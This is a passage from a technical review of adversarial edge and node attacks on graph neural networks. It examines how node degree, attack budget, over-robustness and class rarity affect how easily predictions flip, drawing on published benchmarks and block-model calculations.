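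The smallest budget that flipped a node rose with degree on both Cora and Citeseer, as the averaging model predicts, but it varied a lot around the trend. Zhang and colleagues point to a large group of nodes that flipped after fewer changes than half their number of neighbours. A degree-20 node in that group would need fewer than ten changes. Having many neighbours therefore doesn't guarantee safety, although such a node still needs more changes than most low-degree nodes.

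Degree explains the differences between graphs less well. Attacks on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs that is much denser than the citation graphs, needed 1,961 changes for 250 targets, or nearly eight each, which fits its higher density. But Citeseer needed 444 changes, more than Cora, even though its nodes have fewer edges on average (2.8 against 3.9). In the benchmark, attacks also flipped a smaller share of targets on Citeseer than on Cora at every degree from 1 to 15 except 10, so something other than degree seems to make Citeseer's nodes harder to flip.

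The number of changes needed also depends on the model. On Cora, the same search needed 507 changes against APPNP, about 50% more than against the GCN. APPNP is a GNN that keeps mixing a node's original representation back in as information spreads through the graph. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it depends less on the edges, which agrees with the earlier argument for giving a node's own representation more weight. Such a model could help low-degree nodes in particular, but the total does not show which nodes were harder to attack.

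### Fake nodes and selective attacks

Creating a new account is often easier than forging a link between two existing ones. *Cluster Attack* models this by adding fake nodes to the graph and connecting them to victims. The attack was generally less successful against victims with more neighbours. This is close to a direct test of the dilution argument, because the attack adds false input without removing any of the victim's true neighbours.

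*Cluster Attack* also lets several victims share one fake node by grouping victims with similar scores on a measure of vulnerability. On Cora, the attack succeeded against 72% of victims with this grouping and 62% when the scores were random. So victims differ in which kind of fake neighbour will flip them, as well as how many it takes. Two nodes of degree 1 may therefore be equally exposed but require different fake neighbours.

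Degree can also help an attacker who wants to lower accuracy over the whole graph. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* spends its budget only on the nodes left after three filters. It first excludes nodes that the model already gets wrong, then those with high degree, then those with wide margins. The last two groups are excluded on the reasoning that they take more changes to flip and are less likely to flip anyway.

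The degree filter is based on a comparison of nodes whose predictions changed under an existing attack with nodes whose predictions did not. The two groups differed markedly in degree, which supports the link between low degree and vulnerability. However, the comparison does not show that low degree is the cause, since nodes with few edges may also have narrow margins.

### Low-degree partners or hubs

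The experiments so far concern the degree of the target. Two simple attacks use opposite rules for the degree of the node at the other end of a false edge.

*Structack* favours nodes with few edges. A GCN weights edges to stop hubs from dominating, but this weighting also gives an attacker a reason to use low-degree nodes. The random-edge test described earlier is consistent with that choice.

The benchmark's simple baseline, L¹D-RND, attaches targets to hubs. For each change, it chooses at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it samples some of the target's non-neighbours at random and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it cuts the link to a neighbour whose surroundings have large feature values. It is extremely fast because it never trains a stand-in model.

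Ngo and colleagues compared this baseline with completely random changes, which gives some idea of what the hubs contribute. These are the misclassification rates on Cora in the evasion setting:

| Model | Changes | Baseline | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1 | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| GCN | 5 | 32.1% | 30.4% |
| PNA | 1 | 33.2% | 29.5% |
| PNA | 5 | 53.1% | 39.1% |

Choosing hubs barely helps against a GCN. Against PNA, a model that combines several kinds of aggregation, the baseline was 14 points better than random with five changes, and with one change it beat all six of the more elaborate attacks. This difference is consistent with the value of a hub depending on how the model weights its edges. It does not prove it, because results vary widely between runs, and a version of the baseline that only removed edges did nearly as well against PNA as one that only added them (51.9% versus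 53.6%).

On undefended homophilous graphs, the baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks overall, but it ranked much higher on heterophilous graphs and against some defences. The benchmark is therefore compatible with *Structack*. Low-degree partners suit an attack on a GCN, while hubs can suit attacks in other settings. Neither result changes the finding that, for a fixed budget, predictions are easier to flip for targets with few edges.

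### Evidence that points the other way

Results for global attacks are less consistent. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* did not find the expected concentration of damage among low-degree nodes. In its global attacks, nodes of every degree, from one edge to ten or more, became misclassified at about the same rate at all budgets. This is hard to reconcile with *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, which uses a degree filter because nodes with many edges tended to keep their labels.

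Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. The result in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* combines an undefended GCN with several defended models, and evasion attacks with poisoning attacks. Poisoning can spoil the learned weights, which harms nodes of every degree, and the attacks on one of the defences, SVD-GCN, were designed to use hubs. A strong effect of degree in the undefended GCN could disappear when these results are averaged. The effect may also be weaker when an attacker can choose any edges in the graph. The paper's global attacks tended to use nodes of below-average degree, so low-degree nodes were useful to the attacker even though they were not the main victims.

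Certificates also provide contrary evidence. A certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a node's prediction, so it does not depend on the strength of a particular attack. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), Zügner and Günnemann computed certificates for changes to node features and found medium-degree nodes more robust than both low-degree and high-degree ones.

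That result agrees with the attack experiments for low-degree nodes but not for high-degree ones. When a model takes a plain average over neighbours, each changed feature matters less as neighbours are added, so robustness should keep rising with degree. One possible explanation is that hubs have more mixed neighbourhoods, and so narrower margins than their degree suggests. Another is that the method, which can fail to certify safe nodes, does so more often when many nodes feed into a prediction.

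These certificates also cover only changes to features. An attacker who can change the features of any nearby node has more nodes to choose from around a hub, whereas an attacker who adds edges has to outweigh the hub's existing neighbours. The certificates therefore give good reason not to assume that more edges always help, but they provide little evidence about the false edges used in most of the experiments above.

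### What else differs between low-degree and high-degree nodes

The experiments compare different nodes, which differ in degree and in other ways that affect how easily an attack flips their predictions. None of the experiments changes a node's degree while holding everything else constant.

Margin is the most obvious confounder. In the benchmark, the targets with the narrowest margins were also highly vulnerable, whatever their degree. The table by degree does not adjust for margin, so some of the fall from 88% to 6% may reflect wider margins at high degree. In a GCN, though, wide margins come partly from having many agreeing neighbours, so adjusting for them would remove some of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. The best available evidence that degree matters separately is the earlier finding that degree and margin together predict flips better than margin alone.

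Confidence measurements also hint that vulnerable nodes and low-degree nodes are not the same group. Zhang and colleagues sorted nodes by the smallest budget that flipped them and found that the GCN was overconfident about the easiest ones. Yet, as noted earlier, *WATS* found GNNs underconfident about low-degree nodes. If the easiest nodes to flip were those with the fewest edges, both findings could hardly be true of the same model. The first study's sample probably included nodes that the model already got wrong, which would explain some of the overconfidence. But many fragile nodes may also have a moderate number of edges and sit between two classes.

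Low homophily can make a high-degree node easier to attack than a low-degree one. Suppose a classifier gives each node the majority class among its neighbours. If a node has ten neighbours, all of its own class, an attacker must add eleven false neighbours from a rival class to change its label. If only six of the ten share its class and the other four belong to the rival class, three false neighbours are enough. It takes four to change the label of a degree-3 node whose neighbours all share its class, so that node is slightly safer than the second degree-10 node.

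An experiment will overstate the effect of degree if low-degree nodes in the graph have more mixed neighbourhoods than hubs do, and understate it if hubs have the more mixed neighbourhoods. Position may also distort the measured effect, because nodes at the edge of a graph tend to have few links and may be further from any labelled node.

A cleaner test would match nodes for homophily, distance from labelled nodes and the strength of their own features, then compare the smallest attack budgets that succeed at each degree. Zhang and colleagues' method could supply those budgets. Another option would be to delete some of a node's true edges at random and attack it again. This would change its degree directly, although the model might also need retraining on the sparser graph.

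### When the budget grows with the target

Degree has less effect when the attacker's budget increases with it. Four of the experiments set their budgets by different rules, which are easier to compare as shares of the target's degree. The benchmark's largest budget is fixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* allowed a number of changes equal to the target's degree plus three, Zügner and colleagues allowed the degree plus two, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested budgets proportional to degree.

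| Budget | Share of degree at 1 edge | Share at 10 edges | Effect of degree on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five changes | 500% | 50% | Large |
| Degree plus three | 400% | 130% | Low-degree nodes still easier |
| Degree plus two | 300% | 120% | Very small |
| Equal to degree | 100% | 100% | None |

The middle two rows have nearly the same budgets but different results. Zügner and colleagues' attack flipped almost every target, so its success could vary little with degree. The attack on node embeddings flipped about 78% on average, so its success could still vary with degree. Random changes flipped about 34% overall, and simple comparison methods flipped none of the highest-degree nodes.

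*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* illustrates the last row especially clearly. Its targeted attacks flipped the predictions for the same share of degree-1 nodes with one change as degree-5 nodes with five. Success was independent of degree only when the budget was proportional to degree, so low-degree nodes were again more vulnerable under a fixed budget.

Zhang and colleagues show why no budget of this kind suits every node. On Cora, two existing attacks with budgets equal to degree made more than 750 changes across the 250 targets, over twice as many as MiBTack, and still did not flip every target. Many nodes received more changes than were needed to flip them, and a few received too few.

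Attacks succeed equally often at equal shares, which is slightly surprising because the previous section showed that low-degree nodes are safer under this rule in the averaging model.

One possible explanation is that the false neighbours were strong enough to flip nodes of either degree nearly every time, which fits the earlier finding that a single added edge could flip about 80% of the nodes in Cora. Another is that the degree-1 nodes had a further weakness, such as less reliable features or a narrower margin, that offset their advantage. In that case, low-degree nodes would be vulnerable for reasons beyond having few edges for an attacker to outweigh.

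## When a changed neighbourhood changes the right answer

The success rates in the previous section count every changed prediction as the model's mistake. This convention comes from image classification, where an adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person would still give it the original label. Nobody can check a graph by eye in this way. If an attacker removes a degree-1 paper's only citation and links the paper to another field, only the paper's own text still supports the original label, so a changed prediction may be justified by the evidence.

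Limits on the overall shape of the graph don't remove the problem. Nettack has to keep the degree distribution almost unchanged, but Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that this gives little protection. If one edge joins two theory papers and another joins two neural-networks papers, swapping their ends leaves all four papers with the same degree, but each edge now joins a theory paper to a neural-networks paper. Enough of these swaps turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one.

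### A graph with known right answers

To distinguish a classifier's mistakes from reasonable changes in its predictions, we need to know when the right answer changes. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model. The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability, then draws the node's features from a normal distribution around its class's mean. It joins each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, this gives each node an average of about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, much as in Cora.

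The setting K controls how informative the features are by fixing the distance between the two class means, measured in standard deviations. At K = 0.1 the features are almost useless, and at K = 5 they are nearly enough to determine the class.

Since the recipe is known, Bayes' rule gives the most probable class for any node, and no classifier can do better on average. This Bayes-optimal classifier is the reference. It starts with the odds $r$ that the features give for class A over class B, and each neighbour then changes the odds by a factor of 0.63/0.15, or 4.2:

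$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx r \cdot 4.2^{\,n_A - n_B}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of neighbours in classes A and B. Missing edges also carry a little information, but it cancels out when the classes are the same size. Both classes are equally common in this model, so its results apply to low-degree nodes but not to rare classes.

### A degree-1 example

Suppose a node's only neighbour is in class A, and the node's features favour A by 2 to 1. An attacker then adds false edges from the node to nodes in class B.

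| False edges | Odds of A to B | Right answer | Model predicts A | Model predicts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 to 1 | A | Correct | Ordinary error |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | A | Correct | Adversarial example |
| 2 | 1 to 2.1 | B | Over-robust example | Correct |

Both definitions assume that the model and the reference classify the node the same way on the clean graph. The changed graph is an adversarial example if the model's prediction changes but the reference's label does not. It is an over-robust example if the reference's label changes but the model's prediction does not, so that the prediction is no longer correct. When the reference's label changes, a conventional test wrongly counts the over-robust prediction as a successful defence and the correct prediction as a successful attack.

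Deleting a true edge shifts the odds as much as adding a false one, so replacing the node's only edge has the same effect as adding two false edges.

Both definitions are necessary because a model that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, yet is over-robust whenever the right answer changes. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples and is not over-robust, so robustness in this sense does not conflict with accuracy.

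### How soon the right answer changes

Gosch and colleagues spent each budget in full on false edges to the other class, then counted the nodes whose right answer had changed:

| Changes per node | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Equal to degree | 60.0% | 49.1% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
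| Degree plus two | 100% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Features alone classify 59% of nodes correctly at K = 0.5, 77% at K = 1.5 and 93% at K = 3. Up to K = 3, the edges matter, and the right answer changed on average after no more edge changes than the node had edges, with rare exceptions.

These figures are a problem for the degree-plus-two budget that Zügner and colleagues introduced, because an attacker who uses all of it will usually have changed the right answer as well as the prediction. Attacks with a single edge usually leave the right answer unchanged, so if Cora behaves anything like the block model, most of the single-edge flips that Chen and colleagues found there are real errors.

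The table combines nodes of all degrees, but the right answer changes after fewer false edges for degree-1 nodes. By the odds formula, at K = 1.5, one false edge changes the right answer for about 24% of the degree-1 nodes that the reference classifies correctly. Two change it for about 60%, and five for more than 99%.

### How much robustness is over-robustness

All six GNN designs in the study were over-robust. Gosch and colleagues measured this as the share of the changes a prediction withstood that came after the right answer had changed. If a prediction withstands ten changes but the right answer stays the same for only the first seven, 30% of the model's apparent robustness is over-robustness.

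The result depends heavily on the attack. A deliberately weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. GR-BCD, unlike Nettack, uses the gradients of the model under attack. The table gives the over-robust share for a GCN and for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each edge. The attack budget equals the target's degree.

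| Attack | GCN, K = 0.5 | GCN, K = 1.5 | GAT, K = 0.5 | GAT, K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30.3% | 19.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 2.4% | 15.1% | 11.0% |
| GR-BCD | 7.6% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 3.7% |

A strong attack usually flips the prediction before the right answer changes, leaving little room for over-robustness. Conventional tests with strong attacks therefore ranked the models in much the same order as tests that accounted for changes in the right answer, but with weak attacks the order could differ. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found a related problem, that testing a defence with attacks not designed for it gave overly optimistic estimates of its robustness.

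Part of the cause may be that GNNs make too little use of the edges. At K = 0.5 the GCN classified 71.5% of nodes correctly, while the reference reached 89.8% from the edges alone. A model that gives edges too little weight will also respond too little when the edges change.

Gosch and colleagues tested label propagation as a remedy. It spreads the known labels along the edges and blends them with the GNN's predictions. A standard GNN uses those labels in training but not when it classifies a new node. Adding label propagation to the GCN cut its over-robust share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% at K = 0.5, and raised its accuracy to 86.1%.

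Gosch and colleagues also repeated the tests on a second kind of artificial graph, in which a few early nodes become hubs. Over-robustness was about as common there, and making Nettack preserve the degree distribution barely changed that.

### Ten changes or one?

Nobody has a reference classifier for real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues could only count how many false edges could be added without changing a correct prediction. For a GCN on Cora-ML, the median for degree-1 nodes was more than ten. This seems to contradict the previous section, where attacks flipped 88% of degree-1 targets on Cora, probably with five changes each.

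The choice of statistic can't explain the gap. A median above ten means that fewer than half of the nodes flip within ten changes, so 88% couldn't flip within five if the attacks were equally strong.

The Cora-ML test used a version of the weak attack that picks one wrong class and links the target to papers in that class, starting with those most similar to the target. It never deletes the true edge. Because a GCN sums the neighbours' features and not their labels, a false neighbour that resembles the target hardly changes the sum. In the averaging model from earlier, the degree-1 node that flips after one false neighbour with a score of −1 would need twelve with a score of −0.07.

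The result also depends on which wrong class the attacker targets. Gosch and colleagues ran the attack for each wrong class and reported the easiest and the hardest separately. Their plots of individual nodes show the hardest, so the median of more than ten probably describes an attacker who chose ineffective neighbours and the hardest class. A real attacker would choose effective neighbours and the easiest class.

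The two studies also trained their models differently, but this probably makes the gap between their results harder to explain. Ngo and colleagues used a transductive setting, in which the training graph already contains the test nodes and their true edges. Gosch and colleagues used an inductive one, adding the test nodes only after training. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) proved that a transductive model could resist every evasion attack by storing the clean graph and ignoring any changes. Transductive tests can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, yet the attacks were more effective in Ngo and colleagues' transductive tests.

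A shortage of labels is probably not the reason either. Ngo and colleagues trained on labels for 10% of the nodes, compared with about 80% in the Cora-ML test. When Gosch and colleagues cut the share in that test to about 5%, their GCN became more robust to the weak attack. Degree-1 nodes then withstood more than 40 changes on average when the attacker aimed for the hardest class.

An average like that can be high because some nodes almost never flip, and a median can hide a large fragile minority. Gosch and colleagues suggest that adversarial attacks succeed mainly on the least robust quarter of nodes, and that over-robustness occurs mainly in the most robust quarter. But the same node can have both problems, since a degree-1 paper that would withstand ten badly chosen false edges may flip after one well-chosen edge.

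It is less certain that a GCN is over-robust when its prediction withstands ten changes on Cora-ML. In the block model, a link to class B is evidence for B whatever the neighbour's features are. But in a citation graph, papers with similar vocabularies often cite each other across fields, so ten links to look-alike papers may be weaker evidence of a new topic. Some of the GCN's unchanged predictions could therefore be correct.

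### What budget is fair

The dispute over budgets is partly about what "the right answer" means. An attacker who adds edges in the block model changes the best guess of someone who believes the edges are genuine, but not the node's actual class, which was set by a coin toss.

Suppose an attacker links an ordinary social-media account to a group of spam accounts. The account is still ordinary, so classifying it as spam is a harmful error, though a model that relies on the edges could hardly avoid it. If a spammer instead takes over the account and makes the same links, the correct label changes to spam, but an over-robust model will still classify the account as ordinary. Gosch and colleagues cite this kind of takeover as a reason to reduce over-robustness.

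Someone worried about the first case can reasonably give every target the same budget, because the attacker won't stop once the neighbourhood no longer supports the original label. A success rate of 88% then measures how exposed degree-1 nodes are. It is a poor measure of how well the model classifies nodes from the graph it is given, because in the block model with K = 1.5, five false edges would change the right answer for almost every degree-1 node. Judged by those new answers, the model may be wrong on some of the 12% of targets where the attack failed.

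The follow-up paper proposed a much tighter limit of half the node's degree, rounded down, or a quarter on OGB-arXiv. The half-degree limit allows one change to a node with two or three edges and none to a degree-1 node. This seems too strict for degree-1 nodes, because one false edge leaves the right answer unchanged for about three-quarters of them in the block-model calculation above. It also excludes the most exposed nodes from direct attack. A budget of one edge is easier to justify for these nodes, but two is doubtful.

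The case for some limit on changes per node is strongest in global attacks. A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows about 400 edge changes (the follow-up's figure of 798 counts each edge twice), and the attacker can concentrate them on a few nodes. With budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes that a global attack flipped received more changes than they had edges.

The limit reduces the vulnerability but doesn't eliminate it. With a 25% budget on Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 38.0% without the limit. It still fell to 48.5% with the limit, even though the attacker could not add or remove any edge at a degree-1 node.

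Later work has not settled on one rule. *EvA* (2025), which introduces a global attack, adopts degree-based limits because an attack constrained only by a global budget can more than double a node's degree. *AHSG* (2024) agrees that keeping the budget small or the degree distribution fixed does not preserve a graph's meaning, and criticises earlier attacks for ignoring the information in a model's hidden layers. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) still treats any changed prediction within the budget as a lack of robustness, but it allows a separate budget for each node, so a user could apply a degree-based limit.

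Ngo and colleagues' success rates would be more useful if they were broken down by both degree and budget. The rates for one change would mostly reflect the model's errors, while those for five would show how exposed each node is to a determined attacker.

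## Why rare-class nodes sit closer to the decision boundary

The artificial graphs in the previous section had two classes of equal size, and the attack experiments before them sorted their targets by degree and margin, not by class. Neither set of results therefore applies to rare classes.

There are three reasons to expect rare-class nodes to lie near the decision boundary. The model has few labelled examples to learn where the class ends. Minimising total errors moves the boundary towards the rare class, because it has few nodes to misclassify. Rare-class nodes also tend to have more neighbours from other classes, which aggregation mixes into their representations. Experiments on clean graphs support all three reasons, but the conclusion that rare-class nodes are therefore more vulnerable to attack is mostly inference.

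### Few labels, an unreliable boundary

Suppose that scores average +1 in a rare class and −1 in a common one, with a variance of 1 in each class. A model averages each node's score with that of one neighbour from the same class. It then estimates the centre of each class from the labelled nodes and puts the boundary halfway between the two centres. With 20 labelled nodes in each class, the boundary has a standard error of about 0.11. With 20 in the common class and one in the rare class, the standard error is 0.36.

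Depending on which nodes happen to be labelled, this error can put the boundary much too close to the rare class or farther from it than it should be. A shortage of labels therefore makes the boundary unreliable but does not consistently shift it toward the rare class.

Yun and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with 20 labelled papers in each of four classes and two in each of three rare classes. Cutting the rare classes to one label each lowered the GCN's balanced accuracy, the average of its per-class accuracies, from 68.8% to 60.0%. With five rare classes, the same cut lowered it from 64.9% to 55.1%. But halving the rare-class labels also doubled the class imbalance from 10:1 to 20:1, so the shortage of labels may not be the only cause.

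Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with twelve methods, in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*. They treated the smaller half of each graph's classes as rare and cut the number of training nodes in each to a fifth, a tenth or a twentieth of the number in the largest class, leaving the common classes' training nodes unchanged. The table gives a GCN's recall, the share of a class's test nodes that the model labels correctly. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs. SportsFit is a large e-commerce graph.

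| Label ratio | Cora, common | Cora, rare | SportsFit, common | SportsFit, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 85.8% ± 2.0 | 58.3% ± 4.4 | 89.7% ± 0.2 | 72.8% ± 0.7 |
| 10 to 1 | 87.9% ± 1.3 | 41.3% ± 8.2 | 89.6% ± 0.2 | 73.3% ± 1.3 |
| 20 to 1 | 89.9% ± 1.0 | 24.7% ± 10.2 | 90.1% ± 0.2 | 70.1% ± 1.3 |

On Cora, recall for the rare classes became far more variable as it fell, while recall for the common classes became steadier. One would expect this if the result depended on which few papers happened to have labels.

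On SportsFit, the same ratios did little harm. A twentieth of the largest class's labels is still many labels on a graph that size, so the absolute number of labels seems to matter more than the ratio. However, the two graphs differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of label count. Some of SportsFit's rare classes may also have already been smaller than the target, which would explain why going from 5:1 to 10:1 changed almost nothing.

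### A boundary that favours the common class

The table also contains evidence that the boundary shifts in a consistent direction. On Cora, the GCN's recall for the common classes rose by about four points as the rare classes lost labels, even though the common classes' training nodes stayed the same. All twelve methods had higher common-class recall and lower rare-class recall at 20 to 1 than at 5 to 1, a pattern that random movement of the boundary would not produce so reliably. On PubMed at 20 to 1, the GCN correctly labelled 99.2% of common-class nodes but only 12.4% of rare-class nodes.

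Pretraining on other graphs does not remove the gap. Five of the twelve methods are graph foundation models, which developers train on many graphs and then adapt to one. LLaGA, a foundation model that passes a node's neighbourhood to a language model, scored highest of the twelve on Cora's rare classes at 10 to 1. It reached 54.1% on those classes, against 85.4% on the common ones.

The usual explanation is that the training loss is a sum over labelled nodes, so the common classes contribute most of it and largely determine how the weights change (Wang and Hou, 2021, *Tackling the Imbalance for GNNs*). But even a perfectly trained model would shift its boundary towards the rare class, because any given node is less likely to belong to that class before its features and edges are taken into account.

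The two-class example gives the size of the shift. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary is the midpoint, here zero, as *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) assumes in its own analysis of balanced classes. Now let there be ten common nodes for every rare one, and let $x$ be the average of $n$ independent inputs, counting the node itself. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{rare})}{P(\text{common})} = 2nx - \ln 10$$

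The two classes are equally likely when this is zero, so the best boundary is

$$x = \frac{\ln 10}{2n}$$

The boundary is at 0.58 for a node with one neighbour (n = 2) and at 0.12 for a node with nine (n = 10). The prior matters more for the first node because there is less evidence to offset it.

An attacker now adds one false neighbour from the opposite class, with that class's average score. This changes both the node's average and the boundary, since $n$ rises by one.

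| Node | Average before | Average after | Boundary after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, n = 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | Flips |
| Common, n = 2 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.38 | Holds |
| Rare, n = 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | Holds |
| Common, n = 10 | −1 | −0.82 | 0.10 | Holds |

Only the node in both tails flips. With equal classes, the boundary would have stayed at zero and this node would have held too.

The reason is easier to see if we add up the inputs instead of averaging them. The boundary for the sum is ln(10)/2, or about 1.15, whatever the node's degree, so a skew of 10 to 1 is equivalent to slightly more than one neighbour. At n = 2, it takes one false edge to flip the rare node and four to flip the common one. At n = 10, it takes nine and twelve. The rare node's disadvantage is three edges in both cases, but three edges are most of the protection of a node with one neighbour.

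Real nodes vary around these typical ones. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the shifted boundary misclassifies about 27% of rare nodes at n = 2 before any attack, but only 1.3% of common ones. One false edge then flips about 37% of the correctly classified rare nodes and 5% of the common ones. At n = 10, these flip rates are 0.4% and 0.05%. In this example, rare nodes are therefore both harder to classify and easier to attack, but the difference is large only at low degree.

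Class rarity makes nodes easier to flip only by reducing their margin, which is their distance from the decision boundary. A rare-class node and a common-class node with the same degree and margin are equally easy to flip. An experiment that matched nodes on margin could therefore find no effect of class size, but that would not show that rare classes are safe.

When the skew exceeds about 55 to 1, the typical rare-class node at n = 2 is on the wrong side of the decision boundary before any attack. The misclassification rate excludes such nodes because it counts only those that were classified correctly to begin with.

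The example makes two generous assumptions. First, it uses the best possible boundary at every $n$, whereas a real GNN uses the same weights for nodes of all degrees. The rare node at 0.33 would keep its predicted class if the model's boundary were fixed at 0.12 but change class if it were fixed at 0.58, so the result depends on what the model has learned about degree. Second, the example assumes that a node's true neighbours are independent of one another and all belong to its own class, which is often false for rare classes.

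### Neighbours from other classes

A rare-class node has fewer potential neighbours of its own class. In a 1,000-node graph with the linking probabilities of Gosch and colleagues' block model (0.63% within a class, 0.15% between classes) but class sizes in a 1 to 10 ratio, a rare-class node has about 1.9 neighbours, 30% of them from its own class, while a common-class node has about 5.9, 98% of them from its own class.

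Rare-class nodes in the block model also end up with low degree, although the model does not set degree directly. *GraphSB* (2025), which proposes a rebalancing method, reports that rare-class nodes often have sparser neighbourhoods in practice. But real rare classes can also be more tightly connected than the block model allows, since papers in a small research field may cite each other heavily.

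Wang and Hou measured how mixed neighbourhoods are in five real benchmark graphs, using a label difference index that is 0 if all of a node's neighbours share its class and 1 if they all belong to a single other class. A node with four neighbours, one of them from another class, scores 0.25. Rare classes generally had higher average scores, and accuracy fell as the score rose. One exception was a class in Flickr, a graph of images, which had a low average score but also low accuracy. Wang and Hou attribute this mainly to the common classes' dominance of the training loss. Mixed neighbourhoods and a skewed loss can therefore each lower accuracy on their own.

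The index also varied a lot within classes. In Citeseer, the nodes of one common class mostly had low scores, while those of a rare class were spread fairly evenly from low to high, so some rare-class nodes have good neighbourhoods.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heterophily-Based Graph Neural Network for Imbalanced Classification*, also found lower homophily among Cora's smaller classes. A graph's overall homophily can hide this because the large classes supply most of the edges and so largely determine the average. In Coauthor CS, a network of computer scientists, the largest class is 35 times the size of the smallest, compared with 4.5 times in Cora, yet both graphs have a homophily of about 0.81.

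Neighbours from the common class move a rare node closer to the decision boundary before any attack. In the two-class example, an attacker needs nine false edges to make the model misclassify a rare node with nine neighbours from its own class. If three of the nine come from the common class instead, the sum of the node's inputs drops from 10 to 4, and three false edges are enough to move it across the same boundary. A rare node whose only neighbour is from the common class has an average of zero, so the model misclassifies it even without an attack.

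If aggregation is part of the problem, a model that ignores edges should suffer less. *Geometric Imbalance in Semi-Supervised Node Classification* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without aggregation on Cora. Training on skewed labels spread out a GNN's representations of rare-class nodes and moved the class centres closer together, but it barely changed the representations in a model without aggregation. The paper also proves that the average ambiguity of rare-class nodes rises with the skew, where ambiguity means a node's distance from its own class centre relative to the distances between centres. The proof holds the features and class centres fixed, and the comparison on Cora relies on two-dimensional pictures of the representations. Neither measures how many false edges a node would withstand.

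Mixed neighbourhoods have the weakest numerical support of the three mechanisms. The best figures, from Guo and colleagues, isolate the effect of labels. If the nodes that lost their labels stayed in the graph, as is usual, the test nodes kept the same neighbours at every ratio. In that case, Cora's rare-class recall fell from 58.3% to 24.7% because of scarce labels and the shifted boundary, not because the neighbourhoods changed.

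### Nodes in both tails

Yun and colleagues sorted nodes into four groups by class size and degree. Low degree lowered clean accuracy more than belonging to a rare class did on Cora, but less on Cora-Full. Such comparisons depend on the cut-off for low degree. *Subgraph Federated Learning for Local Generalization* (2025) used the same four groups on Cora but counted only nodes with three or fewer edges as low-degree, because a higher cut-off left too few high-degree nodes in frequent classes.

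The severity of class imbalance matters too. Guo and colleagues measured degree and class gaps separately for GFT, another graph foundation model, on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles. Accuracy was 14.6 points higher for the fifth of nodes with the highest degree than for the fifth with the lowest. The gap in recall between common and rare classes was 6.9 points at a label ratio of 5 to 1 and 30.9 points at 20 to 1. Either low degree or class rarity can therefore be the bigger problem, depending on the label ratio.

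LTE4G, Yun and colleagues' method, trains a specialist classifier for each of their four node groups. It then trains two more classifiers to imitate the specialists, one for the frequent classes and one for the rare ones. To label a new node, it finds the class whose typical representation is most similar to the node's and passes the node to the classifier that covers that class. On Cora with five rare classes of one label each, LTE4G raised balanced accuracy from 55.1% to 70.2%. The gain on the naturally skewed Cora-Full was much smaller, from 52.0% to 54.2%.

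When a class has a single labelled node, grouping nodes by degree helps LTE4G much less than grouping them by class. In a test on Cora with three rare classes, also with one label each, LTE4G reached 70.9% with the full grouping and 69.4% when Yun and colleagues kept the class groups but split each one at random instead of by degree. It reached only 47.4% when they kept the degree groups but replaced the class split with a random one.

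The tests did not include an attacker, who may be able to exploit how LTE4G chooses between its two final classifiers. The choice depends on a representation that a GCN computes from the node's neighbours. If false edges send a rare-class node to the classifier for frequent classes, that classifier cannot label the node correctly, because the node's class is not among its options.

### What attack studies have measured

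No graph study appears to have compared attack success across class sizes among nodes of equal degree. Several studies come close from different directions:

- Fang and colleagues tested defences under attack and compared the results for nodes of low and high degree, but not for rare and common classes.
- Guo and colleagues tested rare classes and damaged graphs, but as separate problems. The damage was random noise in the features or random deletion of edges, and they left adaptive attacks out of scope. Deleting half the edges lowered a graph attention network's overall accuracy by only 1.5 points on average across four graphs, which says little about edges that an attacker chooses.
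- *ZeroGAR* (2026) attacked zero-shot graph models, which label the nodes of a new graph without training on it. Its main results are broken down by graph and by low, medium and high settings, not by class size.
- Qin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *IGL-Bench*, compared 24 methods for skewed graph data and reported on their "robustness", but by this they mean how well a method copes as the skew changes.

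Attacks on fraud detectors, covered in the next section, do target a rare class. Image classifiers provide some indirect evidence, which a later section discusses along with rebalancing.

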